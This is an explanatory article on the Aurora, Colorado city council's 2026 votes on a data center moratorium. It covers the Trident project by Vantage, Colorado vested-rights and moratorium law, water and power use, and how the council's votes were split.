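# The Aurora, Colorado vote against a data center moratorium, and its reversal

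## What a data center moratorium is, and who decides in Aurora

On 26 October 2026 the city council of Aurora, Colorado, a large suburb east of Denver, refused to pause new data centers. It refused again on 9 November. On 23 November it adopted a narrower pause, which runs through September 2027.

Harford (2026) reported the first vote for Sentinel Colorado, the city's newspaper, in *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, and the other two in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push* and *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*. The project behind all three votes was Trident, a data center that Vantage Data Centers proposed near homes in northeast Aurora.

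### The buildings and their neighbors

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Banks, hospitals and websites have relied on data centers for decades with little public attention, but AI has led to larger ones. Training a large AI model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks, and answering users takes many more, running day and night. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a building that needs more electricity also needs more cooling.

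A large data center campus was already under construction in Aurora before the council voted on a pause. The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* described the 80-acre site at the city's eastern edge, near Denver International Airport, with a planned capacity of over 177 megawatts. The campus would be one of the biggest customers of Xcel Energy, the electric utility. At full capacity, it would use about as much electricity as 150,000 average American homes.

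A data center of this kind looks like a very big warehouse with few windows. It needs a substation and high-voltage lines, and its fans and chillers hum through the night. Operators have to run the backup generators, usually diesel, regularly to test them, which makes noise and exhaust even in a year without an outage. Water use depends on the design. Some cooling systems evaporate water, which has to be replaced continually from the city's supply.

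Some of these concerns come from experience. In Aurora, Illinois, a different city, people living near existing data centers had filed dozens of complaints about emissions, noise and vibration before their council acted, according to The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium*. The Center Square reported that residents of the Colorado city worried most about energy and water.

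### How a moratorium works

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on new development of a particular kind, usually while a government writes rules for it. In a city, the council adopts the moratorium. Staff then generally stop accepting or processing applications, so developers can't get the permits they need to build.

*Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the council in neighboring Denver voted unanimously in May 2026 to stop, for one year, accepting and processing zoning permits and site plans for data centers. Work continued on a data center that the company CoreSite was already building in the city, but two more buildings it had planned for the same campus could not proceed.

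The council also has to decide what counts as a data center, since almost every office has a server room. Mattoon, a small city in Illinois, used a size threshold of 21,780 square feet, or half an acre, according to City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Cleveland paused only "standalone, principal-use" projects, according to City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026), so the pause would not apply to a hospital that wants servers in its basement.

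Every pause proposed in Aurora exempted accepted applications, which are development applications the city has formally taken in for review. People who want a moratorium because of one particular project may therefore find that it stops other developers but not that one, if its developer has already filed.

A moratorium normally ends on a set date, unless the council extends it or finishes the rules first. Cleveland's was to last three months, with an option to extend it by up to three more. Charlotte, North Carolina, began its pause in June 2026 and voted to extend it to October 2027 on the same day in October that Aurora, Colorado, rejected a moratorium, according to City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In Aurora, Illinois, staff had 180 days from 25 September 2025 to study utilities, stormwater and costs, draft standards, and define "data center", according to City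 of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium*. The council there passed permanent rules on 25 March 2026, almost exactly 180 days later, according to City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026).

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date and no promise of rules to follow. Permanent zoning rules allow data centers on stated terms. A city might require a setback, which is a minimum distance between the building and homes, or make data centers a conditional use, which the city must approve case by case for each site. A moratorium with no end date looks much like a ban to a developer with a site under contract. Harford (2026), in *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*, reported on 19 October that Aurora's mayor, Mike Coffman, was at one point seeking an "indefinite" moratorium.

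The usual argument for pausing applications while a council writes new rules is that developers who expect stricter standards have a strong reason to file before those standards take effect. Colorado law adds to that incentive by rewarding developers who file early.

### What Colorado law protects

Vested rights protect a developer from rules adopted after a project has reached a certain stage. Colorado's vested rights statute applies to cities with their own charters, including Aurora, and the protection grows as a project advances.

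Owning the land gives a developer almost no protection from a moratorium. Zoning that allows a data center on the site does not by itself create a vested right.

A developer who files a complete first-stage application before the council votes on a moratorium is judged under the old rules through the final decision. According to FindLaw's text of *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 24. Government State § 24-68-102.5*, a city must judge an application for a site-specific plan only by the laws in force on the day the developer submitted it. Under the definitions in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-102*, the application must be "substantially complete" and meet the city's own filing requirements, and if a city reviews projects in several stages, the first-stage filing counts.

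The one exception is that a city may apply a new law to pending applications when it is necessary for the "immediate preservation of public health and safety". A council could try to use this exception to freeze a data center application that has already been filed, but it would have to explain the immediate danger to a judge, which would be hard when the building does not exist yet.

A project has the most protection from a moratorium once the city approves it. Under Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-103*, a vested property right arises when the city approves a site-specific plan after notice and a public hearing. The owner may then finish the project and use it on the approved terms. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-68-105* bars the city from imposing moratoriums and certain other restrictions on the project unless the owner consents, the city pays compensation, or someone discovers a serious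 hazard at the site that nobody could reasonably have found earlier. Compensation covers what the owner spent after approval, including site work, financing fees, architects and lawyers, with interest, but not the lost value of the land. Building, fire and electrical codes that apply to everyone still apply to the project.

Courts can also recognize vested rights beyond those in the statute, under older judge-made law (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 24-68-106*). *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law* (Levy, 1999) explains that this judge-made law protects landowners who have already taken substantial steps on a project.

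Aurora's proposals exempted accepted applications, which was close to what the law would have required anyway. However, the statute goes by when a developer submits a complete application, while the proposals went by when the city accepts one. Some time could pass between the two, and lawyers could argue about how to treat a project during that period.

### How long a city may wait

No Colorado statute expressly gives cities a general power to declare moratoriums. The authority comes from the Colorado Supreme Court's *Droste v. Board of County Commissioners of the County of Pitkin* (2007). In 2003, Pitkin County, which surrounds Aspen, stopped processing development applications in two valleys while it prepared a master plan that the state required. It expected to need 60 days and took about ten months. The Droste family, who owned about 925 acres there, sued, arguing that counties' only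 moratorium power came from a statute that lets them halt building for no more than six months.

The court disagreed. It held that the six-month limit covers pauses that a county adopts without a public hearing. A separate 1974 law gives local governments broad authority over land use, and that authority implies the power to adopt a pause of reasonable length, through a public hearing, while they prepare a plan.

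Justice Allison Eid dissented, and her objection is a good one. The county's ordinance had no end date. It would last until the commissioners chose to end it, and nothing in the text prevented "twenty or thirty months". In her view, the majority had replaced a clear six-month limit with whatever a judge might find reasonable after the landowner had paid for years of litigation.

*Droste* is a limited guide to Aurora because it concerned a county under state orders to write a master plan, and the Drostes did not claim that the pause had taken their property without compensation. Such claims are governed mostly by federal law. The main case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which landowners challenged a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. They argued that the government must automatically pay landowners when it halts all building, even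 temporarily. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule.

Courts instead weigh the circumstances, according to *Constitutional limits on moratoria* (Doering, 2026), a column for the Colorado Municipal League, the association of the state's cities and towns. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had invested based on reasonable expectations, and what kind of action the government took. Merely hoping for a permit counts for little. Pauses of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but length is only one factor. In 2016, Doering noted, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins was not a true "time-out".

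The pause Aurora adopted on 23 November lasts about ten months, nearly the same as Pitkin County's, but unlike Pitkin County's it has an end date. On length alone, it looks fairly safe legally. The indefinite version would have been riskier, because the *Droste* majority let an open-ended ordinance stand only after the county had ended it.

### Who votes, and how

Aurora's council has a mayor and ten members, six from wards and four at large, according to City of Aurora's *Mayor & Council Members*. The charter, in City of Aurora's *3-5 Terms*, sets four-year terms and nonpartisan elections, with about half the seats up every two years. In 2023, voters elected Coffman as mayor, Stephanie Hancock, Angela Lawson and Françoise Bergan in Wards IV to VI, and Alison Coombs and Curtis Gardner at large, according to City of Aurora results. In 2025, voters elected Gianina Horton, Amy Wiles and Ruben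 Medina in Wards I to III, and Rob Andrews and Alli Jackson at large, according to City of Aurora's *2025 Aurora Votes* (2025). The seats filled in 2023 are up again in November 2027, weeks after the pause ends.

Council elections are nonpartisan, but after the 2025 vote, Sentinel Colorado's *See change in Aurora* counted six left-leaning members and four conservatives and Republicans. These blocs do not predict votes on data centers. When Wiles proposed a six-month moratorium in August 2026, the ten members split evenly, so at least one of the six must have voted no.

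The mayor can vote when the council members tie. In 2022, Mayor Mike Coffman cast the deciding vote for a camping ban he had sponsored, which passed 6-5, according to CBS News' *Mayor Mike Coffman Breaks Tie To Pass Aurora Camping Ban*. In August, he broke a tie by voting against Wiles's proposal, which failed 6-5, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*.

A measure's form affects how soon it takes effect. The City of Aurora says all legislation must take the form of an ordinance, which needs six votes. A member introduces the ordinance at one meeting, the city publishes the full text, and the council considers it at a second meeting at least seven days later. The city then publishes it again, and it takes effect 30 days after that. The process takes more than five weeks, during which a developer can read about the coming moratorium and file an application.

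A resolution is a quicker, lighter measure that councils use to state a position or direct staff. An emergency measure is meant to skip some of the waiting. In Aurora, an emergency resolution does not seem to need a larger majority, since the council passed one on police communications by 6-4, as Denver7's *Aurora weighs limits on police communications* reported.

A moratorium adopted this quickly can be void. In 1992 the Colorado Springs council halted new adult businesses, first by a motion and then by a resolution, which kept Darryl Deighton from opening a bookstore that the zoning code allowed. In *Deighton v. City Council of Colorado Springs*, Davidson (1994) held for the state court of appeals that both halts were void, because a moratorium suspends part of the zoning ordinance and only another ordinance can do that. The state supreme court agreed in 1995 to review the case, but Doering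 was still citing the rule to Colorado cities in June 2026.

Wiles's August proposal was an emergency resolution. Colorado Springs had not claimed an emergency, so *Deighton* does not fully settle whether Aurora could have paused data centers by emergency resolution. If one more member had voted yes, a developer might well have challenged the pause in court.

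## August and September 2026: the council chooses rules over a pause

Council member Amy Wiles was not yet asking for a moratorium when she hosted a town hall on data centers in June 2026. Sentinel Colorado reported that she had considered one but now preferred targeted rules, such as a buffer between data centers and neighborhoods. About 80 residents and officials came, according to Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026), and some residents were worried about AI itself. Paige Dayton, 20, said people her age were out of work or wondering how to enter industries that AI was taking over.

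Aurora's zoning already allowed data centers in industrial, airport and office-industrial districts and prohibited them in residential zones. In certain mixed-use areas they were a conditional use, which required public hearings and a final decision by the council. The city had nine data centers, the oldest from the 1990s, and five more in its development process.

### The two votes on 10 August

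By August, Wiles had changed her mind and wanted a pause. Her emergency resolution would have stopped new applications while the city wrote rules on where data centers could go, how far they had to be from homes, and which ones needed special permits.

News outlets disagree about how long her pause would have lasted. Denver7 and The Center Square both described a six-month moratorium. Sentinel Colorado reported that the resolution called for an indefinite pause, and that the council had removed a separate six-month plan from the agenda at the start of the meeting. Perhaps the resolution tied the pause to the adoption of standards, and people expected that to take six months.

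Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Curtis Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson voted against Wiles. The other five members supported her, and Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie, so the resolution failed 6-5.

The council then voted 7-4 for Gardner's alternative, which required the city manager to return within 35 days with standards for future data centers but set no pause in the meantime. The resolution named two rules, a ban on evaporative cooling and a requirement for setbacks and landscape buffers in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. Alison Coombs, Alli Jackson, Ruben Medina and Wiles voted no. Gianina Horton was the only member who backed both resolutions.

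Wiles said her proposal was pro-community, not anti-business, and that the city should "get things right before we get too far down the road". She told The Center Square that a pause would give the council time to research other cities' rules and listen to residents. She also favored requiring a cost-benefit analysis comparing a project's economic value with its demands for water, energy and infrastructure.

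Her opponents did not want to drive business away. City manager Jason Batchelor said data centers had generated more than $24 million in revenue for the city. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what period it covers and whether it accounts for tax breaks. The largest data center, owned by QTS, paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026, but the city had agreed to rebate 40 to 60 percent of its sales and use taxes, up to about $19 million.

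Most of the residents who spoke wanted Wiles's broader rules. Makenna Green told Denver7 that she would rather the city take a measured approach and learn as it went than rush into building. Arvin Martinez worried about a new facility "taking what little water we have" and about neighbors who already struggled with their electricity bills.

Other residents opposed data centers altogether. When the council began drafting standards in late August, Jeffrey McFarland said he was against them because "we're in a drought", according to Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations*. Timothy Elkins asked why the city would plan a new one during the drought. Aurora had limited lawn watering to two days a week since April.

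Coffman said he chose Gardner's version because of its 30-day timeline. That is a good reason to skip a pause if the rules arrive within a month, but developers could keep filing under the old rules until the new ones were finished. Batchelor soon predicted a final vote on the wider set of rules in late September or early October. Council members were still debating whether standards should vary with a data center's size, as Coffman wanted, and Horton wanted a closer look at noise.

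Wiles expected the finished rules to "favor large business over community concerns". Coffman later changed his position, and by 5 October he was seeking to halt the Trident project, according to *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (Harford, 2026).

### What the cooling ban changed

On 14 September, when the 35 days ended, the council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but stalled on residential setbacks, as Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026) reported.

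Evaporative cooling works the way sweat does. In a common design, water picks up heat from the building and flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and takes the heat away.

Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid. The liquid absorbs heat indoors and releases it outdoors, typically to air that fans blow across metal coils. On a hot day the outside air may not be cool enough, so compressors like those in a refrigerator have to do more of the cooling.

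A campus drawing 177 megawatts around the clock would need roughly 1.7 million gallons of water a day to remove all its heat by evaporation. It would produce about 4.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, and evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours. Real consumption would be lower in cool weather or at partial load. The estimate falls within the range of 1 million to 5 million gallons a day that Water Education Colorado, citing The Washington Post, gave for a large data center.

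Aurora's existing data centers use far less water than the estimate of 1 million to 5 million gallons a day that The Center Square applied to the QTS campus. At the June town hall, Aurora Water, the city's utility, said they use an average of 500,000 gallons a month each, mostly for landscaping. That comes to about 150,000 gallons a day for all nine, or 0.3 percent of the city's demand. By the utility's figures, an average golf course uses more than six times as much as the nine combined. The estimate does not fit closed-loop cooling systems like those at QTS's two Aurora centers, which hold 300,000 gallons between them and reuse the water.

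Aurora has avoided water demand on the scale of CoreSite's new campus in Denver. The campus relies on evaporative cooling, and its first phase will need about 235,000 gallons a day, according to Cole, in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules For Data Center Water*. That is more than Aurora's nine data centers use combined.

Aurora had mostly avoided evaporative cooling before the council voted. The utility created limits for large water users in 2023, based on how much water a project needs and how much it loses to evaporation, and the city added them to its code in 2025. Shonnie Cline, the utility's deputy director, told Cole in spring 2026 that new facilities relying on evaporative cooling "are not permitted in Aurora". The AI Now Institute's *Establish Application Process for Large-Quantity Water Users* describes slightly looser limits, under which a project above certain thresholds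 could go ahead if it took measures to make its water use sustainable. The September ban may have ended that exception. It probably saved little water beyond what the utility's limits already saved, though a rule specific to data centers is harder for a future utility manager to relax.

McFarland also objected that a closed loop can leak. It can, but if both QTS centers' cooling systems drained completely, the city would lose less than a third of the water one golf course uses in a day.

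The more serious drawback is higher electricity use. Michael Grassmick, a QTS vice president, told the town hall that the less water a data center needs, the more energy it uses. According to an explainer in The Colorado Sun (2026), a statewide news site, air-cooled chillers use no water but more energy than some alternatives, while cooling towers generally use the most water. The increase in electricity use depends on the design and the weather. A 5 percent increase at a 177-megawatt campus, for example, would add almost 9 megawatts of demand.

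Some of the water use also moves elsewhere, because coal and gas plants use water to make electricity. The Colorado Sun cited a projection that annual on-site water use by data centers in five western states, including Colorado, would grow by about 21,600 acre-feet by 2035. (An acre-foot is roughly 326,000 gallons.) Counting power plants, the total is over 89,700 acre-feet, about three-quarters of it for generating electricity. Closed-loop cooling still makes sense for a city short of water, but counting only on-site water overstates how much a ban would save. Wind and solar power, which need no water, would reduce the off-site use.

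### The campus already under construction

The QTS campus near the airport, with a planned capacity of over 177 megawatts, is the clearest local example of data centers' demand for electricity. The Colorado Sun (2023) reported that its four buildings would reach capacity over ten years, with an expected peak load of 160 megawatts. The investment firm Blackstone owns QTS, which rents computing space to other companies and to government agencies.

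QTS plans to have 138 diesel backup generators there, together able to produce about 345 megawatts, according to *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a policy statement by CRES, a Colorado clean-energy group that wants a moratorium. At the town hall, Grassmick said QTS must report every use of a generator to state air regulators and faces limits on how often and how long it can run them.

A constant load of 177 megawatts uses about 1,550 gigawatt-hours a year. That is nearly 4 percent of the 40,300 gigawatt-hours that Xcel Energy, in a 2023 forecast, expected to sell across its Colorado system in 2030.

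Estimates of how many homes would use as much electricity as the campus range from about 60,000 to 175,000. The Colorado Sun's rule of thumb, 750,000 homes per gigawatt, gives about 133,000 homes using 11,700 kilowatt-hours a year each. CRES repeated an estimate of 175,000 homes, which implies about 8,900 kilowatt-hours each. That estimate is probably closer, because Colorado homes tend to use less electricity than the national average, partly because many heat with gas. Government Technology's ratio of 340,000 homes per gigawatt gives only 60,000 homes. It implies almost three kilowatts per home, which is closer to a home's demand on a hot afternoon than to its average over a year.

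These comparisons assume the campus runs at full capacity, but real load is lower because operators build in spare capacity, tenants fill the halls gradually, and servers are not always busy. At an average load of 70 percent of capacity, annual electricity use would fall to about 1.09 million megawatt-hours. Use could also grow, since QTS said at the town hall that it planned to draw up to 200 megawatts for its Colorado data centers over the next five years.

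### Do data centers pay their own way?

The council had no power over the campus's effect on household electricity bills, because the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates Xcel's rates. Nathan Steele of Xcel said in September that data centers "do not raise your (electricity) rates" and that they "pay their own way" (Harford, 2026, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*).

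Recent bills mostly support him. Xcel's average residential rates in Colorado rose 36.4 percent from 2019 to 2025, against 31.5 percent nationally, according to The Center Square's *Colorado utilities commission approves electric rate increase*. In 2026 the commission approved a further increase of $157 million, or about $5 a month for an average household. But commissioner Eric Blank said Xcel's sales had been declining since 2021 while its spending tripled. A surge in data center demand can't explain rates that rose while the utility was selling less power. Falling sales also spread the cost of the grid over fewer kilowatt-hours, so a large new customer paying full price could lower rates for everyone else.

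Data centers may still be partly responsible. Xcel said some of its spending was to prepare for growing demand, and it expects a large part of that growth to come from data centers.

It is also unclear whether QTS pays full price. QTS paid about $28 million for its own high-voltage line. But in 2023 Xcel proposed a discounted electricity rate for the campus, which would also have exempted QTS from charges for transmission lines and for power bought at times of peak demand. The commission's chief economist, Erin O'Neill, argued that QTS should pay both charges. The state's consumer advocate called the discount an "excessive subsidy" that would probably leave other customers covering some of QTS's costs. The proposed rate was confidential, so the "pay their own way" claim is hard for outsiders to check.

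The amount per household may be small. The advocate's office estimated that serving QTS would cost $86 million in 2034, and it recommended a 10 percent discount in the later years. The discount on a bill of that size would be $8.6 million, or about $5 a year for each of Xcel's 1.6 million Colorado customers if they covered all of it.

The bigger risk comes from power plants Xcel hasn't built yet. Potential data center customers accounted for 62 percent of its projected energy growth, according to Government Technology. Xcel asked to add up to 14,000 megawatts of generation, and the commission allowed about 6,000. Blank called even that "an over $15 billion commitment from customers", CBS News reported. The new plants will also replace old coal units and serve electric cars and heating, but if the expected data centers never open, the remaining customers could be left paying for plants they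 don't need. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that seven prospective data center customers, representing 4,000 megawatts, withdrew their requests to Xcel in one six-month period.

The commission was worried enough to order Xcel to write special terms for very large customers, which Xcel proposed in April 2026. A new customer needing at least 50 megawatts would sign a 15-year contract, pay for at least 80 percent of its contracted power even if it used less, and cover the cost of the new generation and transmission it required. A customer that left early would owe the minimum bills for all the remaining years. Joseph Pereira, the state's consumer advocate, called this "a good framework", though his office and the commission's staff asked for a hearing before the commission decided.

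When Xcel announced the proposal, it said the terms would ensure that large customers "pay their own way", according to tEDmag's *Xcel Energy Proposes Tariff for Colorada Data Centers*. In September, Steele used the same phrase to describe how things already work. Terms like these could make that description true of the next large data center, but the 2023 discount proposal is a good reason to doubt that it is true of QTS.

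## The Trident data center and the neighbors who fought it

Vantage Data Centers wanted to build Trident less than four miles from the QTS campus, beside the E-470 toll highway and near the neighborhoods of Windler and the Reserve at Green Valley Ranch. Vantage is a Denver company that builds very large data centers and leases the space wholesale, mostly to big technology companies.

### What Vantage proposed

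Vantage planned a two-story, 1.5-million-square-foot complex on 108 acres where E-470 meets East 48th Avenue. The Denver Gazette took those figures from Vantage's filings with the city, according to Voltgrid News' *Microsoft Aurora Data Center* (2026). Baxtel's *Vantage*, an industry directory entry, gives the same acreage but describes two buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet, the first planned for 2028. The entry cites the city's case number, so both figures seem to come from city files, and the plan may have changed between versions. Baxtel also lists another 35 acres nearby that Vantage was holding for a possible expansion.

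Even at the larger size of 1.5 million square feet, the two-story buildings would have covered about 17 acres, less than a sixth of the site. If the site were square and the buildings formed a single square block in the middle, the block would sit about 650 feet from every edge. If the block were moved against the highway side, it would leave about 1,300 feet on the opposite side. The real site also needed room for a substation, generators, roads and drainage. Still, a setback of a few hundred feet would probably have changed Trident's layout without stopping the project.

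Judging by similar projects, Trident would plausibly have needed roughly 150 to 400 megawatts, as much electricity as 160,000 to 420,000 households use. QTS planned 177 megawatts nearby, and Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced a 224-megawatt campus near Reno, Nevada. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* estimated that five very large data centers, proposed or under construction in Colorado, could together use as much electricity as 84 percent of the state's households. Colorado has about 2.4 million households, and the Federation equates 100 megawatts with 105,000 households, so the five would average about 380 megawatts each.

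Vantage expected to spend nearly $3 billion on the Nevada campus and to employ more than 1,200 people there, counting both construction workers and permanent staff. Data centers usually need far fewer people to run them than to build them.

### How the project got so far

The land's zoning determines whether Aurora's council votes on a data center. Where the code already allows data centers, the city mainly checks whether the developer's site plan, which shows the buildings, roads, drainage and landscaping, follows the rules. Reviewers can demand changes, but they generally can't reject a plan because the neighbors would prefer something else. Where a data center is a conditional use, the council has the final say.

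Trident's site plan was still in city review in October 2026, according to Baxtel. This doesn't show which approval route the project was on, since a conditional use also needs a site plan. Mayor Mike Coffman tried to halt the project that month, and Harford quoted him as wanting to act "regardless of the litigation risk". His willingness to risk a lawsuit is weak evidence that the council was not due to make the final decision. If it had been, he could have waited and voted no, although developers sue over those decisions too.

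Neighbors can easily miss the early stages on either route. Cities commonly mail notices to the owners of adjoining land and to registered neighborhood groups, and post a sign at the site. In a new subdivision, the letter may go to the homebuilder, and people who buy a house there six months later never see it. They also have little reason to check the city's planning files for empty land beside a highway.

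A public hearing may come too late to help neighbors much. They could have argued there that Trident broke the existing rules, but under Colorado's vested rights law, a stricter setback adopted after Vantage filed would normally not have applied to the project.

Months earlier, in June, council member Amy Wiles had organized a city town hall on data centers after receiving many emails asking for a moratorium, Denver7's *Aurora residents to weigh in on future data center development* reported. She did not want residents to complain a year later that nobody had given them a chance to speak, and told them "this meeting is the chance to do that".

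The complaint came in about three months. A citywide meeting on water, power and zoning is a poor substitute for a letter telling residents about plans for the field behind their homes. A Windler resident who had no opinion on data centers in June had little reason to attend unless they already knew about Trident.

### The protest and the objections

Neighbors planned to fill the council meeting on Monday, 28 September. "We were blindsided by it," Ray Czaplewski said (Harford, 2026, *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday*). At the meeting, one speaker told council members that they too would retire one day, and hoped they would not be "betrayed by developers and government officials" (Harford, 2026, *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*). The remark suggests that some of the neighbors had expected to spend their retirement in the neighborhood.

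The timing made the council look worse because two weeks earlier it had banned evaporative cooling but failed to agree on how far data centers must be from homes. That distance mattered far more than cooling to people living next to a proposed data center.

Opponents of Trident formed a nonprofit, Join Unite. Its objections concerned noise, air pollution, property values and the choice of site.

The sound of a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Close to a long row of fans, the drop is closer to 3 decibels. A steady hum is most noticeable at night, when there is less traffic to cover it. The cooling ban may have made noise harder to control, because a data center that doesn't use evaporation typically needs more outdoor fans and compressors, which can be louder than cooling towers. Quieter fans and sound walls help, but they cost money, and a city can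 require them only after it writes a noise limit into its rules.

The air pollution would have come mainly from backup generators. A 250-megawatt Trident would have had almost 200 diesel generators if it used as many per megawatt as QTS plans for its campus. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which both harm the lungs. Operators usually test generators a few at a time, so on an ordinary day they would emit a small fraction of what all of them could produce together. In a long power cut, most of them could run at once for hours or days, with homes downwind.

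The effect on property values is the hardest to predict. A highway and an airport already affect prices in this part of Aurora, so it would be difficult to isolate the data center's effect. But prices can fall before construction starts if buyers are worried about the project. An owner who has to sell during that period loses money even if the finished building is quiet.

Sentinel Colorado's mid-October editorial *Only facts and details can solve Aurora's data center dilemma* (2026) called for "vetted, site-specific evidence" to separate real hazards from speculation. That was fair, and most of the evidence would not have been hard to produce. An acoustic engineer can use the equipment list and site plan to model the noise at the nearest bedroom window. An air quality model can likewise estimate pollution from the generators. But Vantage, the developer, has the equipment list, so the city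 would have had to make the company hand it over and then pay someone independent to check the results.

Some neighbors would not have wanted a data center of this size near their homes even if it met every noise and pollution limit, so no study could have answered their objection to the site. But Vantage could do more about this objection than any other. Moving Trident would not have reduced its demand for electricity or the number of generators, but it would have taken the noise and exhaust away from these homes.

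### Vantage asks for time

By 22 October, Vantage was looking for another site. It asked Aurora to hold off on the new regulations and a moratorium while it searched, Harford (2026) reported in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*.

Vantage was worried about a moratorium even though the proposals exempted accepted applications, including Trident's, because the exemption covered only the project at East 48th Avenue. To build at a different site, Vantage would normally have to file a new application, which the moratorium could block and the new regulations would cover. A citywide pause would therefore have let Trident proceed near the homes while making it harder to move the project elsewhere.

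The pause that the neighbors' supporters on the council wanted gave Vantage a reason to stay where it was. Delaying the pause would have made it easier for Vantage to leave, but other developers could have used those weeks to file applications under the old rules. The council could have tried to avoid both problems by exempting a relocated Trident from the pause in return for a written promise to give up the first site.

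Another weakness of Vantage's request was that looking for another site did not commit the company to moving. If the search failed, Vantage would still have had its application at East 48th Avenue, and the city would have lost time.

Harford quotes one opponent of the request who rejected any delay to an indefinite moratorium or to rules that would ensure "we never have another Trident situation again". The anger is understandable, but an indefinite moratorium would not have stopped the Trident project, which already existed.

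Almost four weeks later, on 18 November, Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) quoted Mark Freeman of Vantage as saying, "No decision has been made to relocate the project."

### Why Vantage left

Five days later, on 23 November, Vantage said it would no longer pursue the site and was looking at alternatives, according to Voltgrid News. The council adopted its partial moratorium the same day. "I'm just grateful that the nightmare is over with and that you prevailed," Coffman said, according to Harford's report on the vote.

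Vantage reportedly abandoned the site because neighbors opposed the project. Harford (2026) attributed the decision to community concerns about the nearby neighborhoods in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, written on 1 December. The Denver Focal's *Vantage Data Centers Abandons Trident Site in Aurora* (2026) instead linked it to pressure over energy use and transparency. That article relied on a report by the television station 9News and gave neither the project's location nor its size, so Harford's explanation is the better one. It also fits Vantage's decision to move the same project a few miles, which would do little to address complaints about energy use.

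Companies have reasons to give a polite explanation when they leave, and "community concerns" could cover several business problems. A long fight causes delay, and a developer that misses a promised move-in date may lose its tenant. Large technology companies also may not want to move into a building that a whole neighborhood has protested. Vantage could expect a lawsuit from one side or the other, whatever the city decided. The company may also have found better land by then, or had trouble getting enough power at East 48th Avenue, though there is no direct evidence for either.

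The moratorium probably did not force Vantage out, because it exempted accepted applications, but it may have affected the timing. It covered only part of Aurora, so Vantage could still look for land elsewhere in the city, which a citywide moratorium would have prevented. The threat of stricter rules may also have convinced the company that the council would only become less friendly. Either way, the neighbors got Vantage to give up a site where the law gave it considerable protection, which the council had not done through legislation.

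A public statement does not by itself cancel an application, sell the land or stop another developer from proposing something similar. The Denver Focal noted that Vantage's plans for the property were unclear. To be sure that Trident could not return in its old form, neighbors would want the city to confirm that Vantage had formally withdrawn the application, because its filing date protects the project from newer rules.

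Join Unite stayed together after Vantage left. Its members have urged the state to regulate data centers instead of leaving the matter to each city, according to Voltgrid News. Aurora's rules apply only within the city, while a statewide setback would protect people near whichever site Vantage picks next, including those in towns that have not yet thought about data centers.

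## The 26 October vote and the shouts of "shame"

Mayor Mike Coffman cast the vote that defeated the August pause. Eight weeks later, on 5 October, he wanted to halt Trident itself, regardless of the "litigation risk", Harford reported. By 26 October, when the council rejected a moratorium, he had become one of the measure's main supporters.

### Why the mayor changed sides

Public anger is the obvious explanation. Residents had confronted the council over Trident on 28 September, a week before Coffman announced his new position.

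He also had a better reason, which was that the rules were delayed. In August he had preferred Curtis Gardner's resolution because it promised standards in about a month. That month brought a ban on evaporative cooling but no agreement on how far data centers should be from homes. The final vote on the wider rules, which city manager Jason Batchelor had expected by early October, was also running late. Someone who opposed a pause because the rules were nearly ready could reasonably support one after these delays.

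Coffman now wanted to halt Trident, which went much further than the August proposal from Amy Wiles that he had voted against. Wiles's proposal covered future applications, which a city can usually pause without much legal trouble. The city was already reviewing Trident, and halting a project at that stage is much harder to defend in court.

On 15 October Coffman called a special meeting to reconsider the moratorium, which he had helped to defeat. The meeting would have let the council act before its next regular session. Harford (2026), in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*, recalled that Wiles had proposed pausing development while the city wrote new policies.

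He cancelled the meeting four days later. An indefinite moratorium was unlikely to pass "without their votes", he said, according to Harford.

It is odd that he was short of votes, because five members had supported Wiles in August and Coffman's vote would have made six, enough to pass an ordinary ordinance. Either he had lost some of the August supporters, perhaps because the pause had no end date, or he needed more than six votes.

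### Six votes were probably not enough

The second explanation fits what happened on 26 October. Voltgrid News reported that the council blocked a re-vote on the moratorium by 6-5, and that the motion needed seven votes. The outlet did not report which side had the six, but the way Aurora votes suggests a likely answer.

A 6-5 result means that all ten members and the mayor voted. The members therefore probably split 5-5, as they did in August, with Coffman casting the deciding vote. He had spent three weeks trying to stop Trident, and he was seeking a moratorium again by 6 November, according to Harford (2026), in *Aurora Mayor Coffman pursues data center moratorium amid calls for new regs*. He is unlikely to have voted against a re-vote in between, so the six votes were very probably in favor.

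The seven-vote requirement supports the same reading. If six people had voted no, the motion would have failed under any rule, and there would have been little reason to mention the threshold.

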